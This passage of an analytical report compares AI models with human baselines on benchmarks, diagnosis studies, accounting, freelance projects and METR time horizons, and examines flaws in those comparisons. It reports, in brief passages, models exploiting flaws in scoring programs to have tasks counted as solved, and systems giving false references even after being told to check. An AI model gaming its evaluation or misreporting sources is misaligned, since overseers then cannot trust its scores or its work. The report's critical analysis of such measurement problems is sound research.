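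| International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 of 42 points, the gold-medal threshold in 2025 | 28 points (2024) | Equalled in July 2025 | 35 points (Gemini Deep Think, 2025) |

Some of these leads are too small to matter. The 2021 AI Index recorded a lead of half a point on SuperGLUE, and the lead over a single person on ARC-AGI-1 is also half a point.

The lead on GPQA Diamond is much larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) names OpenAI's o3 as the first model to pass the 81.2% expert baseline, with 87.7% in late 2024. o1 had passed the 69.7% expert baseline a few months earlier, so the date when models overtook experts depends little on which baseline is used. On MMLU, the choice of human baseline changes the date by three years, because GPT-3 outscored the crowd workers in the year the test came out.

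GPQA Diamond no longer separates the best models well. OpenAI lists six models that score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven of the test's 198 questions.

The human baseline for MMMU is the best expert's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 points below it in February 2026, so models had probably passed the typical expert some time before.

### Puzzles, computer use and olympiad problems

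Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose unusually fast. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, collected company figures from December 2025 that put Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and the best version of GPT-5.2 at 54.2%. Seven months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a verified score of 90.4% for the model in its title. This is well above any estimate for the average person, but no model can exceed the human panel's score, because it is the maximum of 100%.

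On OSWorld, the best model was still six points behind the students at the end of 2025. By June 2026, all five models in a table from R&D World (2026) scored higher than the students, from 78.7% to 85.4%. The models were tested on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version, while the students took the original, so the exact lead is uncertain. The students also worked quickly, taking a median of about two minutes per task.

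On LongBench v2, which tests understanding of very long documents, the best model that Stanford HAI lists scored 57.7%. Human experts scored 53.7% with 15 minutes per question, and they might well close the 4-point gap if they had time to read the whole document.

The olympiad result is harder to dispute, because the human score comes from a competition among strong and motivated students. The olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computation. A year later, Gemini Deep Think read the problems in ordinary language and earned 35 points within the 4.5 hours that contestants get. That score was exactly the gold-medal threshold, but a few contestants earned all 42 points.

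In early 2026, models were still much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. Stanford HAI reports 97% accuracy on MathArena, which uses newly released competition problems, but says models remained well below people on its proof tasks. On IMO-ProofBench, a separate set of proof problems, GPT-5.2 scored 35.7%, the version of Gemini that won gold scored 65.7%, and Google's Aletheia scored 91.9%. Some systems were therefore already much better at proofs than others, and the weakness has probably shrunk since. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

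### Two hard tests without a human score

Humanity's Last Exam reports no human baseline. The test has 2,500 questions in dozens of academic subjects. Its developers first gave candidate questions to leading models and kept the ones the models got wrong, which is partly why early scores were very low. Those scores did not mean that a typical person would have done better.

As with MMLU, a human score would depend heavily on whether one person or a team of specialists took the test. Part of the rise from 38.3% at the end of 2025 to 65.0% in September 2026 may come from the use of tools. The rise is still good evidence that models improved, but it can't show that they overtook humans.

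The developers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 80% and GPT-6.2 Astra about 72%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also ranks these two models first and second on this set. The refined set has the same limitation, because it only compares models with one another.

The human score of 35% on FrontierMath comes from teams who worked on other problems before Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest level. The top model score on Tier 4 was 31.3% at the end of 2025 and 97.6% nine months later, on a corrected set of problems. A single mathematician would almost certainly score far lower in a few hours, because one problem can take an expert days and the set covers many specialties. Nobody has measured how specialists would do with unlimited time on problems in their own areas.

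### What a percentage of human performance hides

Stanford HAI combines 11 tests in one chart by expressing each score as a percentage of the human baseline:

ratio = 100 × (best model's score that year) / (human score)

A ratio of 105% means the model's score is 5% higher than the human score. Ratios let readers compare tests with different baselines, but they can make very different results look the same. The table applies the formula to an invented example and to some of the scores above.

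| Test | Model | People | Ratio | Model's errors for every 100 human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 90% | 106% | 50 |
| GPQA Diamond, higher baseline | 96.0% | 81.2% | 118% | 21 |
| GPQA Diamond, lower baseline | 96.0% | 69.7% | 138% | 13 |
| OSWorld | 85.4% | 72.4% | 118% | 53 |

In the invented example, the model's advantage looks slight at 106%, although it makes half as many errors as people. GPQA Diamond and OSWorld have the same ratio, but the model makes about a fifth as many errors as people on GPQA and about half as many on OSWorld. For someone who relies on the answers, comparing the number of errors is often more useful.

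The human baseline also limits how high the ratio can go. A perfect model reaches only 111% if people score 90%, but 290% if they score 34.5%, as the crowd workers did on MMLU. A line that flattens slightly above 100% may therefore mean only that the model already answers nearly every question correctly.

Expressing a score as a percentage of the human score gives credit for guessing. Random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions scores 25% on average, which is 31% of the higher expert baseline. Correcting both scores for guessing would reduce the 31% to zero.

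The chart also compares each year's best model on each test with a human score that is often an average. The best model can differ from test to test, so models may appear above the human line on several tests even if no single model is above it on all of those tests.

Readers can easily mistake the ratio for a score. Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from about 60% to close to 100% in 2025. These percentages are presumably ratios, because the top model in Stanford HAI's ranking solved 76.8% of the problems.

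### Where people still lead

People have kept a lead, or lost it only recently, on several tests that most adults find fairly easy.

| Test | People | Best model | Date of the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClockBench (reading clocks with hands) | 90.1% | 50.6%, GPT-5.4 | March 2026 |
| GAIA (practical questions that need web searches and files) | 92% | 74.5% | September 2025 |
| SimpleBench (everyday situations and trick questions) | 83.7% | 81.9%, Claude Fable | 2026 |
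| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 100%, panel | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |

The GAIA score is more than a year old and the clock score predates several generations of models, so neither is good evidence that people are still ahead. The SimpleBench gap is also much smaller than the uncertainty in its human baseline, which comes from only nine people.

In March 2026, the best model scored about 40 points below people on ClockBench, which has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Stanford HAI gives the model's score as 50.1% in one place and 50.6% in another. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

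Models probably struggle to read clocks partly because they have to combine several visual details correctly. They must find the hands, tell the hour hand from the minute hand, judge their directions and convert them into a time. In a 2025 experiment summarised by Stanford HAI, Fu and colleagues trained models further on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but not on distorted dials or clocks with thinner hands. Models that confused the two hands also became worse at judging their direction. Training on more examples of the same kind therefore did not teach the models a general way to read clocks.

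It is less clear that people lead on ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the human result as 100% because people can solve every game, but individuals won fewer than half of their attempts at the games for which ARC Prize lists results. The model's score of 62.7% also depends on how few actions it needs, so it is not the share of games it finished. The model scored below the human panel, but nobody has published an average person's score under the same rule.

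ARC Prize measures efficiency by comparing the model's number of actions with the median among people who completed the level. This median excludes everyone who gave up, so it is a stricter standard than the typical player's performance. With OpenAI's own context management, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize does not report this comparison for the standard harness.

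The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management and no extra reasoning, but 62.7% on the standard harness at the highest reasoning setting. The lower score therefore probably comes mostly from limits on what the model can carry forward between turns, and much less from an inability to work out the rules. OpenAI's context management may also be closer to the conditions of the human test, because people remember their earlier reasoning without choosing which notes to keep.

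### What these tests have in common

Most of the tests on which people outscore the best models require little specialist knowledge, and several involve pictures or a situation that changes as the player acts. Similarly, Haznitrama and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched or beat people on a hard memory test in text but not on the version with images. SimpleBench is the exception because it uses only text. Its questions are hard because they have a familiar but wrong answer that is easy to choose.

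Developers designed these tests around tasks that people could do and models at the time couldn't, so human leads on new tests are partly a result of how the tasks were chosen. The list of tests on which people lead changes as models improve. ARC-AGI-2 would have been on it in November 2025, and by February 2026 a version of Gemini had scored 84.6%.

Newer models have been closing these gaps, but there is little evidence about how much of the improvement comes from scale. The companies don't publish the sizes of most of these models, and nobody has trained a family of models that differ only in size and tested them on clocks or ARC-AGI-3.

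Changes other than model size can have large effects on ARC-AGI-2 scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on its own, according to Buntz, and 54.0% in Stanford HAI's list when software had it refine its answers. The parameters were the same, but the score rose from far below the average person's to about the same level. GPT-5.2 scored almost 10 points higher at its extra-high reasoning setting than at its high setting. Larger models may still benefit more from such methods, as they seem to in mathematics.

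### Placing groups of people on one scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to replace separate baselines with a few general human levels. It treated each group of people as another model and added their published scores to the Rosetta scale. This scale combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one capability number. The Lab then estimated when the best models passed each group.

| Group | Capability | When models passed it |
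|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet passed in the lab's data |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

A skilled generalist ranks just below Claude 3 Opus, and a domain expert ranks level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strongest model in the lab's data is GPT-5, at 2.81. The lab extended the trend of the three best models in a straight line to estimate when a model would match the top human performer, and got a 95% range from May 2027 to March 2028.

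The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough update of the last two rows. One unit on the Rosetta scale is about 24 index points, and GPT-5 scores 150 on the index. The committee is 0.16 units above GPT-5, or at about 154, which Gemini 3 Pro reached in November 2025. The top performer would be at about 191. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, so if the record rises 14 or 15 points a year, it would reach 191 in early 2028, near the end of the lab's range. The conversion is approximate because the lab recalculated the scale, and its value for GPT-5 differs from the 2.65 that Ho and colleagues published.

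The human levels themselves are much less certain than these decimals suggest, since each rests on two to four scores.

| Group | Scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|
| Average human | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalist | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
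| Top performer | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

Several of these numbers are poor measures of a group's ability. The experts' MMLU score is an estimate that nobody achieved, and the committee's 79.6% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another. The top performer's score on MATH is one medallist's, and models have already exceeded it, so it can't explain why the top-performer group is so far above GPT-5. The explanation is probably GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a photograph was taken, and where the 90% is a top player's score. The forecast for 2027 may therefore depend more on that player's skill at geography than on the ability of the best human scientists.

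### Why the average person outranked the experts

The ranking of the groups leaves out eight benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. Including them puts the average person above the domain experts.

Rearranging the formula behind the Rosetta scale helps explain this result. A group that scored q on a test of difficulty D and slope α has the capability

C = D + ln(q / (1 − q)) / α

Suppose a common-sense test is very hard for models, with a difficulty of 2.8, while a science test has a difficulty of 2.2. Both have a slope of 4. These numbers are invented.

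1. Average people score 84% on the common-sense test, so their capability is 2.8 + 1.66 / 4 = 3.21.

2. Experts score 81% on the science test, so their capability is 2.2 + 1.45 / 4 = 2.56.

3. Average people now rank above experts, although neither group took the other's test. The formula even predicts that average people would score 98% on the science test.

The prediction is absurd because D measures how hard a test is for models. A model that can do the tests that are hardest for other models can usually do the easier ones too, but this order of difficulty doesn't hold for people. For example, a person may correctly answer a trick question about everyday life that a model gets wrong, yet know none of the graduate-level chemistry that the model knows.

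The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab thinks missing data probably cause the problem, since average people have no scores on the hard science tests. When it filled the gaps with estimates, most expert groups moved back above the average person, who was still rated too high. More real scores would help, but a person who scores 84% on common sense and near chance in chemistry still wouldn't fit anywhere on a scale that treats chemistry as the easier test.

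Removing the common-sense tests restores the expected order, but also removes many of the tests on which people did best against models. The claim that models passed the average human in late 2022 therefore applies only to technical and scientific benchmarks, as the lab says. On the tests it removed, the same people would have stayed ahead much longer. The lab is working on a version with several scales, which could place a model above people in one area and below them in another.

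Even within science, "expert level" combines the abilities of many people, because each GPQA expert answered questions only in their own subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 96% across physics, chemistry and biology, and a single expert would be unlikely to come close to that score. Comparing the model with specialists in their own fields therefore understates how much wider a range of such questions it can answer than any one person.

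## Do models outperform professionals at professional work?

Exam questions usually supply the necessary facts and each has one correct answer, whereas professionals often have to find the facts first, and their clients may disagree about whether the work is good. In recent studies of diagnosis, error-finding and accounting, AI systems beat professionals by wide margins, but on long projects the best models meet the required standard only about a fifth of the time. Most of these results date from October and November 2026, so little of the difference can be due to some studies testing newer models.

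### Diagnosing patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* comparing MAI-DxO with doctors. MAI-DxO is a system in which language models play several medical roles, propose competing diagnoses and discuss which test to order next. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure.

1. A participant, either a doctor or an AI system, receives a short description of a patient.

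2. The participant asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals only what the participant asks for.

3. The participant commits to a diagnosis, and the researchers compare it with the one on record.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
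|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients who then entered hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians could consult reference works, and the tests they chose would have cost two to three times as much as MAI-DxO's. But the physicians worked alone on simulated cases, and in practice a generalist would normally ask a specialist about such a difficult case.

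MAI-DxO is a system built around models, so its scores overstate what a model can do by itself. In the 2025 version, the surrounding software raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. If the gain was similar in 2026, the models alone would still have scored far above the physicians.

Conditions had a larger effect on the human score. In 2025, 21 American and British physicians averaged 20% on the journal cases, against 85.5% for MAI-DxO, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. Those physicians had no reference works. The human score rose by 16 points between the two versions, while the system's score barely changed, although the second group of physicians may also have been better at such cases.

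The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they aren't a random sample of patients. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that each case needed an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and that direct admissions to resuscitation were excluded. When the file didn't contain the answer to a question, the Gatekeeper could make one up. Clinicians also reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the answer key's diagnosis in 13 (18%). Unless they chose records that looked doubtful, many of the other diagnoses are probably wrong too. These errors could shift both scores by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the 33-point gap.

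Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, found a much smaller lead. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center used the records of patients the hospital's emergency department had already treated. They judged diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

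The 12-point lead in the Boston study is probably a better guide to what a single model added at the time, while the 33-point lead comes from a newer system that could also choose its own questions. Neither study measured whether patients recovered better. Microsoft plans a trial at the same Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly.

### Finding faults in research papers

In an October 2026 preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave 15 language models a task from a 2008 experiment. In the original, 607 reviewers assessed three clinical trial reports without knowing that researchers had planted errors in them, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients to groups. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. According to the Polish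 technology site Geekweek, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and even the weakest model found more than half.

The human score is probably too low, because nobody had asked the reviewers in 2008 to list every error. Many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model won't stop looking. The models also had knowledge of today's guidelines for conducting clinical trials, not all of which were in common use in 2008.

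Rust's team repeated the test on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and detection reached 99%. This makes it less likely that the models scored high by remembering the old papers.

However, a high detection rate is only useful if the model doesn't flag everything as faulty. Models reported faults in 14–29% of unaltered controls. Suppose a journal asks a model to check 1,000 procedures, of which 100 are faulty, and the model catches 96 of them.

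| False-alarm rate | False alarms among the 900 sound procedures | Share of all alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 126 | 43% |
| 29% | 261 | 27% |

The real figures may be better, since published papers contain faults that nobody planted. The models most often flagged conclusions as unsupported by the results, and some of those flags were probably correct. A fair comparison with people would also need the human reviewers' false-alarm rate. Without it, the study is good evidence that models find more errors than people do in an ordinary review, but weaker evidence that they are better at telling sound work from faulty work.

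A whole review is harder to mark because there is no list of planted errors to check it against. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus with 134 reviews by well-paid experts for a Harvard service. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors looked at ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

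The editors' verdict is much better evidence than GPT-5.5's, since a model may favour writing that resembles its own. But 87% would be 26 out of 30 judgements, a small sample for the claim in the title. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the paper interesting but overclaimed. King and Worthington cite two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. In a study of 119 articles, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In a study of 40 manuscripts, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.

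### Closing a company's books

Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, describes how Mercor hired 12 licensed junior accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience. They completed four simplified tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. Each task required them to find the right figures in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table, as accountants do at the end of a month. Mercor recruits experts and sells data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in tests like its own.

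| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | About 37% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30–180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per marking criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

The model got a perfect score, and even the best accountant in the study did worse. Mercor had wanted to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the perfect score left no room for improvement.

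The accountants averaged 37% on tasks that Mercor had originally written to defeat models, with added requirements that were easy to miss. A single overlooked figure could make several later ones wrong, and the accountants had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. Their score therefore doesn't mean that accountants get most of their ordinary work wrong. Mercor had expected about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, so the result was close to its prediction.

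The model's lead is too large to be explained by the choice of 12 people. It is less clear how far the lead extends to other accounting work, because the 20 perfect attempts were on only four tasks. Barton says the study tested skills at which models are especially strong, such as following detailed instructions, and left out communication with clients.

### Blind comparison with an expert's work

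Many professional products, such as a legal memo or a sales presentation, have no single correct version, so experts in OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, chose which of two pieces of work they preferred. GDPval covers 44 occupations.

1. An experienced professional writes a task based on real work and produces a finished piece.

2. A model receives the same instructions and files and produces its own piece.

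3. Other experts in the occupation compare the two without knowing which is which.

4. The model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work is better than the professional's or equally good.

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model at launch, with 47.6%. Three months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. These figures measure preference, not the share of tasks the models did correctly.

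The experts often disagreed. The business site Under30CEO reports that they agreed with one another 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks. To see what that does to a score, suppose there are no ties and each expert independently picks the better piece with probability r. Two experts then agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

Setting this equal to 0.71 gives an r of about 0.82. A model whose work was better every time would therefore score only 82%, and one whose work was better 90% of the time would score 76%. A model exactly level with the professionals would score 50%. Disagreement between experts can hide a large lead by either side, but it is unlikely to make the clearly worse side look clearly better.

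In GDPval, the model receives everything it needs and produces one finished product, which made sense when models couldn't work independently for hours. Newer tests from other organisations require the model to find more of the information itself. OpenAI still uses a second, internal version of GDPval, which appears among the release charts Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

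### Long and open-ended work

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects include architectural drawings, video animation and computer games, and half took more than about 11 hours. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

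At launch, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By October 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. On 240 projects, these scores correspond to 51, 50 and 43 successes, so the top two models are one project apart. The rise since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. A model works in a simulated office and gets up to eight hours per task. In one finance task, a fund is buying most of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. When GDPx launched in early November, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude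 Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that at launch, no model scored above zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon did in finance. All eleven fields have equal weight, so Opus 5.5, with zeros in those two, must have averaged nearly 15% on the other nine to score 12% overall. Safety filters also lowered some scores by blocking models from attempting certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

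SemiAnalysis wanted a test that left even the best models plenty of room to improve, so low scores were partly intended. The 14 companies that supplied the tasks sell training data to AI developers and benefit when a test exposes weaknesses. The failures are still real, but the GDPx leaderboard ranks only models, so we can't tell from the 19.3% score whether a lawyer or a banker would do better under the same rules.

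*‘Far from human level’* (The College Fix, 2026) reports that a University of California, Berkeley, study tested popular models on job tasks from more than 50 industries, and all of them scored below 25%. Those scores are far from human level only if people score much higher on the same tasks. The report dates from July 2026, so it predates several of the strongest models.

### Unpublished mathematics

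First Proof tested models on ten research problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not yet published, so the answers were very unlikely to have been in the training data. Anonymous experts in each field graded the results. Husain reports in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that none of the four systems matched a top mathematician. Some gave false references even when told to check.

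The human benchmark here is a perfect score, because people had solved all ten problems before the test began. No single mathematician had to attempt all ten, and a specialist in one field might well have failed on most of the problems outside it. The four systems fell short of the people who knew each problem best, but this is little evidence of whether they would beat an average mathematician given the same amount of time.

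The choice of systems also limits the result. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was the only commercial model, and the others came from academic groups at UCLA, Princeton and ETH Zurich. Google's Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos did not take part, because First Proof couldn't verify that they would work without human help. The test took place in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra helped improve a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, so it is weak evidence about the best systems at the end of the year.

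### How METR's time horizon works

For its time horizon, METR uses people's working times to measure how difficult tasks are, and doesn't compare people's scores with a model's.

1. Skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and this average is the length of the task. Where it has no such times, METR estimates the length.

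2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.

3. METR fits an S-curve that relates the chance of success, P, to the logarithm of the task's length, t:

   P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

   β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

4. METR also finds the length at which the same curve reaches 80%. This 80% horizon is always shorter.

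The table shows an invented model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6.

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

This model's 80% horizon is only a fifth of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is more useful for work that has to be right most of the time, but even an 80% success rate would be too low for many jobs.

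METR's 50% horizon for GPT-4, from March 2023, is 3.5 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated three years later, it is at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. METR gives only a lower limit because it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

How METR treats cheating can also change the result a great deal. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so much on this choice that METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Suppose a model attempts 12 tasks that each take people about eight hours, and the scoring program accepts ten of its answers, but the model got six of those by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Its success rate is 83% if METR counts the six as successes, 33% if it counts them as failures, and 67% if it drops them. The model's 50% horizon could therefore be well above or well below eight hours.

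Measuring the horizon in human working time makes it easy to understand, but doesn't show that a model outperforms people. METR measures a task's length from successful attempts, so a task can count as eight hours long even if most of the people who tried it gave up. The horizon would be the same whether a person's success rate on such tasks was above or below 50%. A model with a 16-hour horizon may also finish a 16-hour task in minutes.

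The unit also depends on whose work is timed. METR found in a 2025 paper that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take an employee who knows the program less than two. Contractors are a fair comparison for a model that sees the program for the first time, but a horizon based on their times overstates how much of an experienced employee's day the model could take over.

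### Why the results differ so much

Longer tasks are usually harder for models, as METR's curve shows, but length explains only part of the gap. Half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took about 11 hours or less, so a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on well over a fifth of them if the software horizon applied to all work. The best models on the index are newer than Mythos Preview, yet they succeed on only 21%. A program can check the result of a software task, so models can practise such tasks intensively and test their own work as they go. They have much less to check their work against when they produce an animation or a floor plan.

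Finding the facts can be a large part of professional work. GDPval supplies the facts, and Microsoft's Gatekeeper answers any question the system asks. Mercor's accountants and models had to search through files, but the tasks were well defined. On GDPx, the model must also work out which of 2,000 files matter. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. That weakness would be minor on a test with precise instructions but serious in a job where the client's request is vague.

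Marking can change a score even more. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of a legal task's 20 requirements. It scores 90% on average if each requirement earns part of the mark, but 12% if it must meet all 20 to pass. GDPx marks law and finance as pass or fail by default, which helps explain the zeros. Another legal test, the Professional Reasoning Benchmark, gives marks for each requirement met, and Scale Labs lists a best score of about 62%. The tasks and models also differ, so marking can't explain the entire gap. The pass-or-fail score is more useful to a client who needs a contract without errors, and the partial-credit score to one who has a lawyer correct the draft.

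The choice of professionals matters in a less obvious way.

| Study | Best AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, difficult cases | 83.2% | 36.1%, generalists working alone |
| Diagnosis, emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8%, generalists working alone |
| Planted errors | 96% | 27%, reviewers whom nobody had asked for a full list |
| Month-end accounting | 100% | About 37%, junior accountants |
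| Remote Labor Index | 21.25% | Work that a freelancer had already completed |
| First Proof | No system matched the experts | Problems that mathematicians had already solved |
| GDPx | 19.3% | No people on the leaderboard |

AI systems won by a wide margin where researchers had given people a set of tasks and counted how often they failed. The Remote Labor Index and First Proof instead compare AI with work that somebody had already finished successfully, so people could not fail. The panel's 100% on ARC-AGI-2 has the same weakness. If Scale Labs gave each Remote Labor Index project to another randomly chosen freelancer, some would miss the standard too, especially on projects outside their specialty. Conversely, specialists in the relevant disease would probably have scored above 36.1% on the journal cases.

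The studies suggest that current AI systems outperform generalists and junior professionals on some well-defined tasks where all the information is text and a correct result is easy to recognise. These systems do not yet reliably match the person a client would choose for a long project. No study has given typical professionals and the best models the same long, open-ended tasks under the same rules.

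### Model size and newer releases

None of these studies isolates the effect of model size. Mercor plotted scores against release dates. GPT-4o scored near zero, o3 passed the average accountant in spring 2025, GPT-5 reached about 69%, and Opus 5 reached 100%. The Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons also compare successive releases, which differ in much more than size.

The closest thing to a comparison by size is between models of the same generation that a company sells at different prices. On the launch leaderboard in SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12.0% and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 8.2%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6% and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna scored 5.1%. The cheaper models are probably smaller, but neither company publishes parameter counts, and the models may also have been trained differently. Open-weight models, whose sizes are public, found 66–89%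 of the planted errors in the trial reports. Researchers could plot those scores against size, although the models would still differ in training.

The best-isolated effect in these studies is MAI-DxO's 11-point average gain in 2025, which came from software that organised the work of existing models without adding parameters to them.

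## Does a higher score show a higher ability?

A test score is weaker evidence of ability if the model saw the questions during training, if the questions or official answers contain errors, or if a test designed for people measures something else in a model. Each problem has one effect on the claim that scale improves performance and a different effect on the claim that the best models outperform people.

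### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It is hard to rule out for a test like MMLU, whose questions have been public since 2020. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tests six models for it in three ways, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. All six are now well behind the best models.

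The researchers first searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They called a question contaminated if the results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the right answer. About 71 questions (13.8%) met both conditions. The search shows that these questions are online, but not that any model trained on them. The researchers also estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to scores, but they did not measure this effect. They calculated it by multiplying accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

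In the second experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 other MMLU questions from six subjects. The indirect version of each question described the main person or thing instead of naming it. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, and accuracy in law and ethics fell by 19.8 points.

| Model | Original wording | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 62.5% |
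| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 26.0% |

A model that had memorised the original wording would lose points in this way, but so would one that had never seen the questions if the new versions were harder. An indirect question adds a step because the model must first work out what the description refers to. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning of some questions, and the paper describes no human check of the rewritten versions. GPT-4o was the only model whose score did not fall. Testing people on both versions would show how much harder the rewording made the questions.

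The large drops in law and ethics are especially uncertain. Each subject had only about 17 questions, so a drop of 19.8 points is about three questions per model. The paper's results by subject also imply an average drop of 11.5 points instead of 7.0, although both averages should describe the same answers. Reddy M and Karmakar link the drops to high contamination, but neither of the two subjects whose questions they reworded is among the 15 most contaminated in their web search. They compare these subjects with accounting and philosophy instead.

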